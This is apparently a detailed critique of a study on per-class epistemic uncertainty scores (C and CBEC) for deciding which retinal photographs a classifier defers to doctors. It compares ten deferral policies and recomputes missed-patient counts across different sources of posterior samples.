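Their motive is that uncertainty about one class may matter more than uncertainty about the others, for example if one sub-type of a disease needs expensive treatment. They illustrate this with an ensemble trained on images from whole-body scans of 1,014 patients. For one patient with several tumours, uncertainty was low for melanoma but high for lung cancer and lymphoma. They suggest that experts could label more examples of only those two classes, but the example does not test whether this would help.

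Variance has the drawback of always being small for rare classes. Each sampled probability p lies between 0 and 1, so p² is never larger than p. The variance is the average of p², minus m², where m is the average of p. It therefore cannot exceed m − m², or m(1 − m). This limit is 0.25 for a class with an average probability of 0.5, but only 0.0099 for one with an average of 0.01. It holds even when the samples disagree completely, with each at 0 or 1.

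In the eye data of Toure and Stephens, grade 3 had an average probability of about 0.06, which limits its variance to 0.056. Ranking photographs by this variance therefore favours those to which the model gives a substantial probability of grade 3. A photograph that the model would label healthy gets a low score even if a few samples indicate severe disease.

### Deriving the C score

Toure and Stephens start from mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the samples. They then look for each class's contribution to it.

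The entropy of a sample is a sum with one term, −p ln p, for each class. The first derivative of this term is −1 − ln p, and the second is −1/p. Each term contains only one class's probability, so the second derivatives have no cross terms between classes. This is why the result splits neatly by class. Expanding a term to second order around the average m gives:

−p ln p ≈ −m ln m − (1 + ln m)(p − m) − (p − m)² / (2m)

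Now average over the samples. The middle part disappears because p − m averages to zero, and the average of (p − m)² is v. The average entropy term for the class is therefore lower than −m ln m by about v/(2m). Adding these differences over all classes gives the mutual information:

Mutual information ≈ Σₖ vₖ / (2mₖ)

The score C for a class is its term in this sum:

C = v / (2m)

For photograph H, v is 0.04 for both grade 0 and grade 3. Their averages are 0.6 and 0.4, so C is 0.033 for grade 0 and 0.050 for grade 3. The sum is 0.083, close to the exact mutual information of 0.086. Photograph G has the same two values for grades 0 and 1, and its C for grade 3 is zero.

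Dividing by the average gives more weight to disagreement about improbable classes. A variance of 0.0004 gives C = 0.01 for a class with an average probability of 0.02, but only 0.0004 for one with an average of 0.5. Since v is at most m(1 − m), C is at most (1 − m)/2. For very improbable classes, this limit approaches 0.5, while the limit on v approaches zero.

Toure and Stephens use either the largest C among the critical classes or their sum as the deferral score. On their 7,948 test photographs, the sum over all classes ranked cases almost exactly as mutual information did, with a rank correlation of 0.998. A large change in which photographs go to the doctor must therefore come from selecting classes rather than summing over all of them.

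They also use C to describe different kinds of error. Their network labelled 107 grade 3 photographs as grade 0 and 220 as grade 2. Average mutual information was similar for the two groups, at 0.024 and 0.027, but the values of C were distributed differently.

| True grade → label | Photographs | C, grade 0 | C, grade 1 | C, grade 2 | C, grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 0 | 107 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
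| 3 → 2 | 220 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| 2 → 0 | 548 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| 0 → 0 | 5,447 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

Toure and Stephens read the first two rows as different paths of confusion that call for different training data. The other rows suggest a simpler explanation, that the profile depends mainly on the label. Grade 2 and grade 3 photographs labelled healthy have almost the same profile, and correctly labelled healthy ones have a similar profile at a lower level. When only two classes share the probability, their variances are equal, so the less probable one always has the higher C.

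### Other ways to divide uncertainty by class

Mutual information can also be split exactly into contributions from each class. A class's contribution is the average of p ln(p/m) over the samples, counting samples where p is zero as zero. For photograph H, grade 0 contributes 0.034 and grade 3 contributes 0.052, for a total of 0.086. The calculation uses the same samples as C and takes almost no extra computation.

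Toure and Stephens prefer C because the exact contribution, like variance, shrinks to zero as a class becomes rarer. Suppose one of 100 samples gives a class a probability of 1 and the rest give it 0. The exact contribution is 0.046, while C is 0.495. The exact contribution can never exceed −m ln m, which goes to zero with m, so when C stays near 0.5 for a rare class, it no longer approximates that class's share of mutual information. C may still be a good deferral score in such cases, but the derivation from mutual information no longer supports it. None of their ten deferral policies uses the exact split, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the approximation from that of selecting critical classes.

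One-against-the-rest mutual information scores a class by merging all the others into one and applying the usual formula to the resulting yes-or-no question. Each score is exact for its own question, but the scores don't add up to the mutual information of the whole prediction. For photograph H, the score is 0.086 for grade 0 and 0.086 for grade 3, so the sum counts the same disagreement twice. A class's score also doesn't show which other class is competing with it.

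A clinic that cares only about treatment can instead merge the grades into two groups, safe and critical, before computing mutual information. The result is 0.086 for H and zero for G. Toure and Stephens mention in a footnote that this score practically tied with their best one in the main experiment. They left it out of the comparison partly because the calculation failed for some photographs where the average probability of the safe group was close to 0 or 1. The usual fix is to set 0 ln 0 to zero. With that fix, the two-group score is a strong alternative because it needs neither an approximation nor division by the mean.

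Dirichlet-based scores come from evidential networks, which output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over probability vectors. If the total evidence is S, a class with average probability m has variance m(1 − m)/(S + 1), and C becomes (1 − m)/(2(S + 1)). With S = 9, C is 0.049 for a class with an average of 0.02 and 0.025 for one with an average of 0.5.

The Dirichlet formula cannot represent disagreement specific to one class. If two photographs have the same average class probabilities and the same total evidence, the formula gives each class the same variance in both, even if an ensemble would disagree about grade 3 on only one of them. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) loosens this restriction by using a distribution with more parameters, and it keeps a direct formula for per-class variance. Toure and Stephens make no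 assumption about the shape of the distribution, but their method needs many samples.

### Checking the approximation

The expansion behind C stops at the second-order term. The size of the next term gives a warning of when this may be too early. For each class, that term is the third central moment (the average of (p − m)³) divided by 6m². Dividing its absolute value by C gives the skewness check:

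Skewness ratio = |average of (p − m)³| / (3 × m × v)

The ratio is zero when the samples lie symmetrically around their average. It is large when most samples are near zero and a few are much higher, which is common for rare classes. Toure and Stephens treat C as reliable when the ratio is below 0.3, a practical tolerance that they don't derive from theory. The table shows the share of test photographs that met this tolerance for each method of producing samples.

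| Source of samples | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 95% | 97% | 82% | 63% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 92% | 85% |
| Dropout | 88% | 72% | 54% | 22% |

The approximation is therefore least reliable for the grades that matter most. With the Bayesian network, only 57% of photographs met the tolerance for all four grades. With dropout, the median ratio for grade 3 was 1.125, so the neglected term was typically larger than C.

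C can be inaccurate even when the check passes, because later terms can also be large. If a class has probabilities of 0 and 0.04 in two samples, they are symmetric around 0.02, so the ratio is zero. C is 0.010, but the exact contribution is 0.014, so C is 28% too low. C can also be close to the exact contribution when the check fails. For samples of 0, 0, 0 and 0.08, the ratio is 0.67, yet C is 0.030 and the exact contribution is 0.028.

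Adding the third-order term as a correction would make the result in this last case less accurate, lowering it to 0.010. In the example with one confident sample in 100, the corrected value would be negative. Toure and Stephens therefore use the term only as a warning. A clinic that wants accurate shares of mutual information can compute the exact split, which needs no check.

### Confusion between safe and critical classes

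C for a critical class can be high when the patient would get treatment anyway. Suppose the samples for photograph J are (0, 0, 0.8, 0.2) and (0, 0, 0.4, 0.6). They differ only in how they split the probability between grades 2 and 3, which are both critical. The largest C among the critical classes is 0.050, the same as for H, although no sample gives J any chance of being healthy.

Toure and Stephens designed a score for confusion across the boundary between safe and critical classes. They call it CBEC, for cross-boundary epistemic confusion. It takes each pair of a safe class i and a critical class j, computes the correlation rᵢⱼ between their probabilities across the samples, and adds up:

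CBEC = Σ √(Cᵢ × Cⱼ) × max(0, −rᵢⱼ)

A negative correlation means that one class tends to gain probability when the other loses it. In photograph H, grade 0 gains exactly what grade 3 loses, and vice versa, so the correlation is −1 and CBEC is √(0.033 × 0.050), or 0.041. In G and J, probability moves only between grades on the same side of the boundary, so CBEC is zero.

The square root limits the effect of errors in C. If a skewed distribution inflates C for a critical class by a factor of four, that class's terms in CBEC only double. The correlation comes directly from the samples and doesn't depend on the expansion, but it needs enough samples. With five ensemble members, the estimated correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.5 when the true value is zero, so CBEC can be well above zero by chance.

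Some negative correlation is also unavoidable because the probabilities sum to one, so when one class gains probability, others must lose it. CBEC is informative only because it shows which class loses. In the eye data, the average of this quantity was highest for grades 0 and 2, at 0.0051, compared with 0.0024 for grades 0 and 3. The four pairs that cross the boundary averaged 0.0020, about five times the 0.0004 for grades 2 and 3. Toure and Stephens report a ratio of 10.6, apparently because their average for the critical grades includes the zeros on the diagonal of their table.

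Scores restricted to critical classes can miss unfamiliar inputs. In another experiment, Toure and Stephens trained a network on adult intensive-care records to predict whether a patient would die, then gave it records of newborns. Average C rose by a factor of 2.15 for the survival class but only 1.30 for the death class. The sum of C across both classes distinguished newborns from adults with an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.740 for the death class alone. A clinic that also wants to catch unusual patients should therefore keep a score that covers all classes.

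### Axioms for uncertainty measures

No dataset lists the correct epistemic uncertainty of each photograph. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) points out that no such ground truth exists, because epistemic uncertainty is not a property of the data. Some researchers therefore judge measures by axioms, which are properties that any sensible measure should have. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, proposed a widely used list. Five of its properties concern epistemic uncertainty:

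| Property | Summed variance | Mutual information | Sum of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never negative | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zero when all samples agree | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Highest when every probability vector is equally plausible | No | No | No |
| Rises when samples spread out around the same average | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unchanged when all samples shift by the same amount | Yes | No | No |

The third property treats a uniform distribution over probability vectors as complete ignorance. With two classes, the mutual information of this distribution is 0.19, compared with 0.69 for the earlier photograph with conflicting samples of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Wimmer and colleagues object that the conflicting samples contain some information, because they indicate that the answer is certain one way or the other. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance. The sum of C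 is also lower for the uniform distribution, at 0.17 compared with 0.50 for the photograph.

Papers disagree on the fourth property, but C has no advantage over exact mutual information there. Sale and colleagues prove that mutual information always rises when a distribution spreads out around the same average, and Hofman and colleagues show more generally that epistemic measures derived this way never fall. Mutual information rises because the entropy of the average stays the same, while the average entropy of the samples falls as they move towards the extremes. Toure and Stephens present the property as an advantage of C, citing a proposition by Wimmer and colleagues, but the example behind that proposition compares a distribution with an average of 0.7 to one with an average of 0.5, so it doesn't test a spread around the same average.

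Variance satisfies the fifth property, but the sum of C does not. Suppose two samples give one class in a two-class problem probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4. The sum of C is 0.0238. Adding 0.15 to both probabilities leaves the variance unchanged but lowers the sum to 0.0202. Toure and Stephens accept this violation deliberately, because a measure that ignores the average probability cannot give more weight to rare classes.

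The axioms don't determine whether this is a good trade-off. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) argue that uncertainty measures follow from the choice of model and loss, and that researchers need not defend them as basic concepts. Squared error leads to variance and log loss leads to mutual information, but neither loss reflects how serious missed diseases and false alarms are for the clinic.

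### How far dividing by the average helps

C gives rare classes more weight than variance does, but it doesn't make common and rare classes fully comparable. Suppose two samples give a class probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03. The variance is 0.0001 and C is 0.0025. If the class is ten times rarer, with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.003, the relative disagreement is the same, but the variance falls by a factor of 100 and C by a factor of ten. Dividing by m² instead of m would keep the score constant, but it would also make the score even more sensitive to tiny probabilities.

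An experiment by Toure and Stephens on clothing images partly supports the weighting. They removed 90% of the training images for one of four classes. The average probability of that class fell from 0.93 to 0.73, its variance rose by a factor of 2.7, and the class's C rose by a factor of 4.2. But the average never came close to zero, so the experiment didn't test the range where the limit on variance is tight.

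With many classes, the weighting inflates the sum. Its maximum is (K − 1)/2, while that of mutual information is ln K. These are 1.5 and 1.4 for four classes, but 49.5 and 4.6 for 100. In tests with a pretrained image network and a new final part that produced the samples, the sum of C exceeded mutual information by the following factors:

| Source of samples | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
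|---|---|---|
| Low-rank Bayesian network | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| Full Bayesian network | 1.35 | 1.59 |
| Dropout | 1.62 | 1.89 |

Toure and Stephens estimate that the sum can grow with the square of the number of classes, but its maximum grows only in proportion to the number of classes. They assume the same variance for every class, which the limit m(1 − m) rules out once the average probabilities are small enough.

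They suggest either summing C over only the most probable classes, which could leave out a rare critical class, or multiplying each C by m before summing. The second remedy gives m × v/(2m) = v/2, which is half the raw variance, so it brings back the problem that C was meant to solve. A clinic that uses only the C of a few critical classes can avoid the inflated sum, though errors in those individual values remain.

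### Ignorance and expected cost

Once the table of losses is fixed, the expected loss from keeping a model's label depends only on the averaged class probabilities. Even a perfect measure of the model's epistemic uncertainty about a class would not give this expected loss. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also bases decisions on expected loss.

In the earlier clinic example, a missed critical case carries a loss of 10, a false alarm a loss of 1 and a perfect review a loss of 0.5. For one photograph, the probability of a critical class is 0 in one sample and 0.04 in the other. For another photograph, it is 0.30 in every sample.

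| | Samples 0 and 0.04 | All samples 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| C for the critical class | 0.010 | 0 |
| Cheapest label | Safe | Critical |
| Expected cost of that label | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Best action | Keep | Defer |

C ranks the photographs in the wrong order because it is zero whenever the samples agree, no matter how dangerous the case is. If the classifier used the most probable class, it would label the second photograph safe, at an expected cost of 3, and C would still be zero.

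CBEC can fail in the same way. Suppose that in every sample, grades 0 and 1 have a total probability of 0.5, as do grades 2 and 3. The split within each pair varies independently of the other pair, and the average probabilities are (0.30, 0.20, 0.25, 0.25). Grade 0 is the most probable, so the classifier sends the patient home despite a 50% chance that they need treatment. CBEC is zero because no probability moves between the two pairs.

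Per-class disagreement may still improve deferral by revealing errors in the averaged probabilities, but this depends on the quality of the samples. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes testing whether reported epistemic uncertainty matches how far the predictions scatter around the truth, which ordinary calibration doesn't check. In the paper's experiments, methods with similar predictive performance differed substantially on this test.

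Dividing by m may also help because it shifts reviews towards photographs that the classifier would label safe. The classifier can miss a critical case only in these photographs, where the critical classes usually have low average probabilities. Raw variance tends to be highest when the average probability is nearer 0.5, where the classifier may already give a critical label. C could therefore reduce missed cases even if it measured the model's ignorance no better than variance does. A baseline that uses the averaged probabilities to defer only photographs labelled safe would help to separate the effect of this shift from that of measuring ignorance better.

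## Ten deferral policies compared on eye-disease images

Toure and Stephens compared their structured epistemic scores with simpler ones by ranking the same retinal photographs with ten deferral policies. Their best per-class score had an average critical false negative rate about a third lower than mutual information did. But the number of missed patients fell by much less, and the ranking of the policies changed when the posterior samples came from a different network.

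### The photographs and the network

Toure and Stephens pooled 39,970 photographs from three public collections: 35,108 from EyePACS, 3,662 from APTOS 2019 and 1,200 from Messidor-2. They merged the two most severe of the usual five grades because both require urgent referral and one had too few examples. This left four grades, of which 0 and 1 are safe and 2 and 3 are critical. They used 28,018 photographs for training, 4,004 for validation and 7,948 for testing, and no patient appears in more than one set.

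The classifier is a Bayesian version of EfficientNet-B4, a standard image network. It produced 30 posterior samples per photograph, and the predicted label was the grade with the highest average probability across those samples.

| True grade | Test photographs | Correct label | Labelled grade 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no disease) | 5,584 | 5,447 | 5,447 |
| 1 (mild) | 587 | 0 | 497 |
| 2 (moderate) | 1,322 | 735 | 548 |
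| 3 (severe) | 455 | 128 | 107 |

This classifier is weak, with an accuracy of 79.4%, compared with 70.3% for calling every photograph healthy. It never recognises mild disease (grade 1), but this matters little here because that grade needs no treatment. Its serious error is labelling 655 of the 1,777 critical photographs as healthy, which gives a critical false negative rate of 0.369 without any deferral. It labels only about 227 safe photographs as critical.

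### Ten ways to rank the same photographs

Four of the policies do not consider which grades are critical: MaxProb, predictive entropy, mutual information and the variance summed over all grades. The other six use the list of critical grades. Two of these use the C scores of grades 2 and 3 (variance divided by twice the average probability), one taking the larger score and the other the sum. Two more do the same with the raw variances. Another computes one-against-the-rest mutual information for each critical grade and adds the two results. The last, CBEC, measures how much probability shifts between safe and critical grades across the samples.

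All ten policies use the same samples and labels, so they differ only in the order in which they defer photographs. For each policy, Toure and Stephens computed the critical false negative rate at 200 evenly spaced coverage levels and took the area under the resulting curve. The table gives this area averaged over 200 bootstrap samples of the test set.

| Policy | Uses the list of critical grades | Area | Rate at 80% coverage | Accuracy at 80% coverage |
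|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest critical C | Yes | 0.285 | 0.302 | 82.7% |
| Sum of critical C | Yes | 0.327 | 0.321 | 83.1% |
| CBEC | Yes | 0.416 | 0.335 | 84.0% |
| Mutual information | No | 0.436 | 0.339 | 83.8% |
| One-against-the-rest mutual information | Yes | 0.452 | 0.367 | 83.8% |
| Summed variance, all grades | No | 0.457 | 0.341 | 84.0% |
| Predictive entropy | No | 0.604 | 0.401 | 84.2% |
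| Largest critical variance | Yes | 0.606 | 0.379 | 84.2% |
| MaxProb | No | 0.639 | 0.439 | 84.6% |
| Sum of critical variances | Yes | 0.650 | 0.409 | 84.3% |

Toure and Stephens report in the abstract of their published paper that the largest critical C reduced the area by 34.7% compared with mutual information and 56.2% compared with variance. The reduction compared with MaxProb is 55%. The difference from mutual information is too large to be an accident of which photographs were in the test set, since the largest critical C had the lower area in all 200 bootstrap samples. CBEC beat mutual information in 95% of the samples, just short of the 97.5% that Toure and Stephens require for significance.

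On average, random deferral leaves the critical false negative rate at 0.369 at every coverage level, so its area is also 0.369. Only the two C policies do better. By this measure, the other eight, including mutual information, entropy and MaxProb, would be worse than deferring photographs at random.

MaxProb probably has such a high area because this network is most confident when it labels a photograph healthy. At 10% coverage, the classifier keeps 795 photographs. If it labels them all healthy and five are critical, it misses all five critical cases and the rate is 100%, although only five patients go untreated. That 100% counts as much towards the area as the rate at 80% coverage.

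On plain errors, the order reverses, as the theory of matching the score to the loss predicts. The area under the ordinary error curve is 0.126 for MaxProb, 0.127 for entropy and 0.143 for the largest critical C. Toure and Stephens call the last figure competitive and conclude that targeting the critical grades doesn't sacrifice overall accuracy. But at 80% coverage, where the classifier keeps about 6,358 photographs, it labels about 1,100 of them wrongly under the largest critical C, compared with 979 under MaxProb.

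### From rates to missed patients

Toure and Stephens report rates, not numbers of missed patients, so the counts in this part are recomputed from their published figures. At 80% coverage, the largest critical C leaves 1,293 critical photographs with the classifier, and multiplying by the rate of 0.302 gives 390 missed cases. Mutual information leaves 1,183 at a rate of 0.339, which gives 401. Entropy defers 42.1% of the critical photographs and leaves 1,029 at a rate of 0.401, which gives 413.

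| | Random deferral (on average) | Largest critical C | Mutual information | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical photographs kept | 1,422 | 1,293 | 1,183 | 1,029 |
| Missed cases among them | 524 | 390 | 401 | 413 |
| Critical false negative rate | 0.369 | 0.302 | 0.339 | 0.401 |
| Missed cases / all critical cases | 29.5% | 22.0% | 22.6% | 23.2% |
| Critical photographs deferred | 355 | 484 | 594 | 748 |
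| Of these, labelled safe by the classifier | 131 | 265 | 254 | 242 |
| Of these, already labelled critical | 224 | 219 | 340 | 506 |
| Safe photographs deferred | 1,234 | 1,106 | 996 | 842 |

The rate under entropy is 33% higher than under the largest critical C, but the number of missed patients is only 6% higher. The rest of the gap comes from the rate's divisor, which shrinks more under entropy because entropy sends the doctor 506 patients whom the classifier had already labelled critical, compared with 219 for the largest critical C. The same happens with mutual information, whose rate is 12% higher than under the largest critical C while the number of missed patients is 3% higher.

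The largest critical C defers fewer critical photographs than mutual information and has a lower rate on those it keeps, which Toure and Stephens call "the hallmark of a well-targeted deferral policy". But every policy defers 1,590 photographs at this coverage, so one that defers fewer critical photographs must defer more safe ones. The largest critical C sends the doctor 1,106 safe photographs and entropy sends 842. Neither kind of review is obviously more useful, since a doctor might correct the grade of a photograph already labelled critical or cancel a false alarm on a safe one.

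Under each of the three policies, about one in six reviewed cases is a patient the classifier would have missed, compared with one in twelve under random deferral. The largest critical C finds 40% of the 655 missed cases, mutual information 39% and entropy 37%, whereas a perfect ranking would put all of them among the 1,590 reviews.

With a reviewer who makes no mistakes, deferral can only reduce the number of missed cases, so MaxProb's higher rate at 80% coverage (0.439, compared with 0.369 without deferral) doesn't mean that it harms patients. Toure and Stephens don't give the number of critical photographs that MaxProb keeps, so its number of missed cases is unknown. If it kept as many as entropy does, it would leave about 452 missed cases, which is better than random deferral but clearly worse than the other three policies. To match the 390 missed cases of the largest critical C, it would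 have to defer half of all critical photographs.

It is also unclear whether the gap of about 23 patients between entropy and the largest critical C would recur with other photographs. Toure and Stephens give the two rates as 0.302 ± 0.013 and 0.401 ± 0.016. These margins match one standard deviation for proportions of this size, so 95% intervals would be about twice as wide. A margin of 0.013 on 1,293 photographs corresponds to 17 patients. Toure and Stephens compared the policies' areas on each bootstrap sample, but not the number of patients each policy missed.

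A clinic would also have to weigh missed patients against other mistakes, including mild disease labelled healthy, false alarms and confusion between grades 2 and 3. The largest critical C leaves about 710 of these other mistakes, and entropy leaves about 592. Compared with entropy, the largest critical C therefore avoids 23 missed cases but leaves about 118 more of the other mistakes, which is worthwhile if a missed case is more than about five times as bad as the average other mistake. Many clinics would accept that ratio, but the choice is much closer than it appears from the areas of 0.285 and 0.604.

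These counts are for 80% coverage, the only level at which the paper gives the number of critical photographs kept. The policies could differ more when the doctor reads half of the photographs.

### Changing the source of the samples

Toure and Stephens then repeated the comparison with two other sources of posterior samples. One was an ordinary EfficientNet-B4 with dropout before its last layer, run 30 times per photograph, and the other was an ensemble of five networks. They left several policies out of the ensemble test, including entropy and MaxProb.

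| Policy | Area, Bayesian network | Area, dropout | Area, ensemble | Rate at 80%, dropout | Rate at 80%, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest critical C | 0.285 | 0.419 | 0.390 | 0.390 | 0.314 |
| Sum of critical C | 0.327 | 0.436 | 0.406 | 0.404 | 0.333 |
| CBEC | 0.416 | 0.197 | 0.223 | 0.316 | 0.237 |
| Mutual information | 0.436 | 0.425 | 0.354 | 0.459 | – |
| One-against-the-rest mutual information | 0.452 | 0.526 | – | 0.556 | – |
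| Summed variance, all grades | 0.457 | 0.364 | – | 0.410 | – |
| Predictive entropy | 0.604 | 0.249 | – | 0.294 | – |
| Largest critical variance | 0.606 | 0.424 | 0.408 | 0.451 | 0.362 |
| MaxProb | 0.639 | 0.268 | – | 0.340 | – |
| Sum of critical variances | 0.650 | 0.463 | 0.447 | 0.527 | 0.414 |

With dropout, the largest critical C drops from first place to fifth, and its area is almost the same as that of mutual information. CBEC ranks first in every bootstrap sample, with an area 53.6% lower than that of mutual information. Entropy and MaxProb come next, although they were among the worst policies with the Bayesian network. At 80% coverage, entropy has the lowest rate of all ten policies, at 0.294 against 0.316 for CBEC. On this evidence, a clinic with dropout samples and enough doctors to read a fifth of its photographs would have little reason to choose a structured score.

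CBEC also does best with the ensemble, on both the area and the 80% rate. Its area of 0.223 is 37% below that of mutual information. CBEC beats the other per-class scores too, but the ensemble comparison leaves out entropy, which did so well with dropout, so we can't tell whether CBEC also beats the simple scores.

With the ensemble, the largest critical C does worse than mutual information, at 0.390 against 0.354. Dividing the variance by the average probability does help with all three sources. The sum of critical C has a lower area than the sum of critical variances by 0.32 with the Bayesian network, 0.03 with dropout and 0.04 with the ensemble.

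Someone choosing a complete system could also compare across networks. Dropout with plain entropy has a lower area (0.249) than the Bayesian network with its best score (0.285), and its accuracy at 80% coverage is 87.1%, compared with 82.7%. In this experiment, a clinic using the Bayesian network would gain more by switching to dropout than by replacing entropy with a per-class score. Part of that gain comes from better predicted labels, so it is weak evidence about which score best ranks a given set of predictions.

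### Explaining the reversal

Toure and Stephens had not expected the ranking to change so much. They write that the method of approximating the posterior "shaped metric behaviour at least as strongly as the metric itself". They attribute the change to dropout's more skewed samples for the rare grades, which make C less reliable. The median skewness ratio for grade 3 is 0.218 with the Bayesian network and 1.125 with dropout, against a tolerance of 0.3. For grade 2, the ratio rises from 0.124 to 0.264.

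According to this account, CBEC suffers less because it depends less on the accuracy of C. Toure and Stephens also cite Lewis Smith and Yarin Gal's finding that dropout can be confident on inputs far from any training data. They suggest that entropy does well with dropout because it includes aleatoric uncertainty, which adds information that the coarser samples lack.

Based on this, Toure and Stephens advise users on their project page to use the largest critical C when the skewness ratios are low and CBEC when they are high. The ensemble result contradicts this rule. At least 85% of the photographs meet the tolerance at every grade, and the sum of C over all grades is within 0.4% of mutual information. Users following the rule would therefore choose the largest critical C, but CBEC's area is 43% lower.

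Other results also suggest that skewness is only part of the cause. One-against-the-rest mutual information doesn't use the approximation, yet it ranks last with dropout. The raw variances don't use it either, and they still do much worse than entropy. The biggest changes are in entropy and MaxProb, whose areas fall by more than half. Both depend only on the average probabilities, so the improvement must come from changes in those averages and the labels they produce, not from the shape of the samples around them.

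Apart from the difference in samples, the dropout network is more accurate on the photographs it keeps under every ranking policy. It may also be confident about more of the photographs it correctly labels critical, which would lower the critical false negative rate at low coverage for any policy that keeps confident predictions. The rate is very sensitive to how many of these photographs are kept. Counting the critical photographs each network keeps at 20% or 40% coverage would test this explanation.

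How the samples were produced may also matter. Dropout acts only before the last layer, so all 30 runs share the same image features and can differ only in how they combine them. Geifman and El-Yaniv also applied dropout only near the end of their network, and the spread across runs ranked ImageNet errors poorly. The ensemble members also share a starting network, which Toure and Stephens fine-tuned with a different random seed for each member. None of the three tests uses networks trained separately from scratch, which is the usual way to build an ensemble.

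### Where the gain comes from

The largest critical C uses the list of critical grades, which mutual information does not, and it gives more weight to disagreement about improbable grades. Comparing the two scores can't separate the effects of these two differences.

With the Bayesian network, the two-group mutual information from Toure and Stephens' footnote, which merges the grades into safe and critical, has an area of 0.284. The area is 0.285 for the largest critical C and 0.436 for ordinary mutual information. Each of the first two scores had the lowest area in about half of the bootstrap samples. Merging the grades therefore produces the whole gain over ordinary mutual information, without dividing by the average probability or computing a separate score for each class.

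The list isn't enough on its own, though. The policy based on the raw variances of the critical grades uses the list but does worse than mutual information, which doesn't use it. One-against-the-rest mutual information also uses the list and has an area of 0.452. It counts disagreement between grades 2 and 3 even though both lead to treatment, so it defers patients who are already going to see a doctor. Merging the grades removes this disagreement.

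The average scores for different kinds of error fit this explanation. Mutual information averages about the same for severe cases that the network labels moderate (0.027) as for moderate cases that it labels healthy (0.025), although only the second group goes home untreated. The higher of the two critical C averages is 0.008 for the first group and 0.013 for the second, so the largest critical C tends to pick out the dangerous mistakes. However, the 128 correctly labeled severe cases have an average C of 0.017 for grade 2, so this score also sends many of them to the doctor without reducing the number of missed cases.

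The experiment does not include a policy that uses the list of critical grades but ignores disagreement between samples. The obvious one would score each photograph by its total average probability of grades 2 and 3. If the classifier labels a photograph safe and this total is 0.3, a perfect reviewer prevents 0.3 missed cases on average. Reviewing a photograph already labelled critical prevents none. So if the probabilities are correct, the best way to reduce missed cases is to review the photographs labelled safe, starting with the highest totals.

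*Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, a study with only two classes, hints at what such a comparison might find. It separates safe from critical at the same grade as Toure and Stephens. With two classes, all confusion is between safe and critical, so MaxProb has the same information about the classes as any other score. The test used 1,878 photographs from DDR, another public collection, and 844 of the photographs needed referral. Without deferral, one network with a Bayesian last layer missed 129 of those 844.

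| Score used to defer 20% | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb or entropy | 72 | 194 |
| Variance between samples | 75 | 224 |
| Mutual information | 83 | 223 |

Random deferral would leave about 103 missed cases. All three rankings do better, and the simple scores leave the fewest missed cases and false alarms. The policies keep similar numbers of diseased photographs, between about 674 and 696, so rates and counts lead to the same conclusion here. The differences are small and come from a single trained network, and mutual information may do better when the whole network is Bayesian. Still, there is no sign in this study that, with equal class information, ranking by disagreement between samples finds missed cases better than ranking by the average probabilities.

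*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022), an earlier benchmark on the same disease, used total uncertainty for referral on the theoretical grounds that both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can lead to a wrong prediction. In Toure and Stephens' test, the policies that did best with the Bayesian network measure only epistemic uncertainty, and ordinary entropy, which measures both, did worse. These results do not directly test the earlier choice, because the entropy covers all four grades, while their merged mutual information covers just the safe and critical groups. The entropy of those two groups would be the proper comparison.

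### A more decisive comparison

Toure and Stephens have released their code and trained models, so other researchers could add the missing policies without training a network. They would need to include the total critical probability, MaxProb and entropy on the merged groups, and the expected loss computed from a table of losses. Merged mutual information also belongs among the main policies. If it clearly beat merged MaxProb on the same labels, that would be good evidence that disagreement between samples helps. A tie would mean that the gain comes from the list of critical grades.

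The comparison also needs a control for the cut-off between labels. This network misses 655 critical cases and raises only about 227 false alarms, so it is strongly biased towards "safe", partly because it picks the single most probable grade. A photograph with average probabilities of (0.40, 0.05, 0.30, 0.25) gets the label "healthy" even though its total critical probability is 0.55. Merging the grades into "safe" and "critical" before choosing the label would correct this without any human review. A lower cut-off for "critical" would find more critical cases but also raise more false alarms.

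The RETFound study shows why the cut-off matters. On photographs from APTOS, one of its networks missed three cases and raised 30 false alarms at the usual cut-off of 0.5. Deferring the 73 most uncertain of 366 photographs by entropy left no missed cases among the rest. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2 without deferring any photographs also eliminated missed cases, but increased false alarms to 67. A clinic might prefer deferral, because the doctor reads 73 photographs and the classifier raises fewer false alarms on the others. But it can compare the two options only if researchers report both. In a new comparison, researchers should choose the cut-off on the 4,004 validation photographs and then apply every deferral policy to the resulting labels.

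Each policy's results should include the number of missed cases, the number of other mistakes and the number of critical photographs kept, at several coverage levels. The missed cases should be given as a share of all 1,777 critical photographs. This would let readers compare MaxProb with the other policies, which the published figures don't allow. The ensemble test should cover all ten original policies, including entropy and MaxProb.

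Researchers would also have to train each kind of network several times. For the bootstrap, they should resample patients instead of photographs, because photographs of one patient's two eyes are likely to produce similar errors.

Toure and Stephens note that CBEC requires someone to decide which classes are safe and which are critical, and that they tested only a few ways of producing posterior samples. They consider better training of fully Bayesian networks more promising than refining methods added to a finished network, partly because of separate tests with label noise. The retinal results support that view less, since the lowest areas came from dropout (0.197) and the ensemble (0.223), not from the fully Bayesian network.

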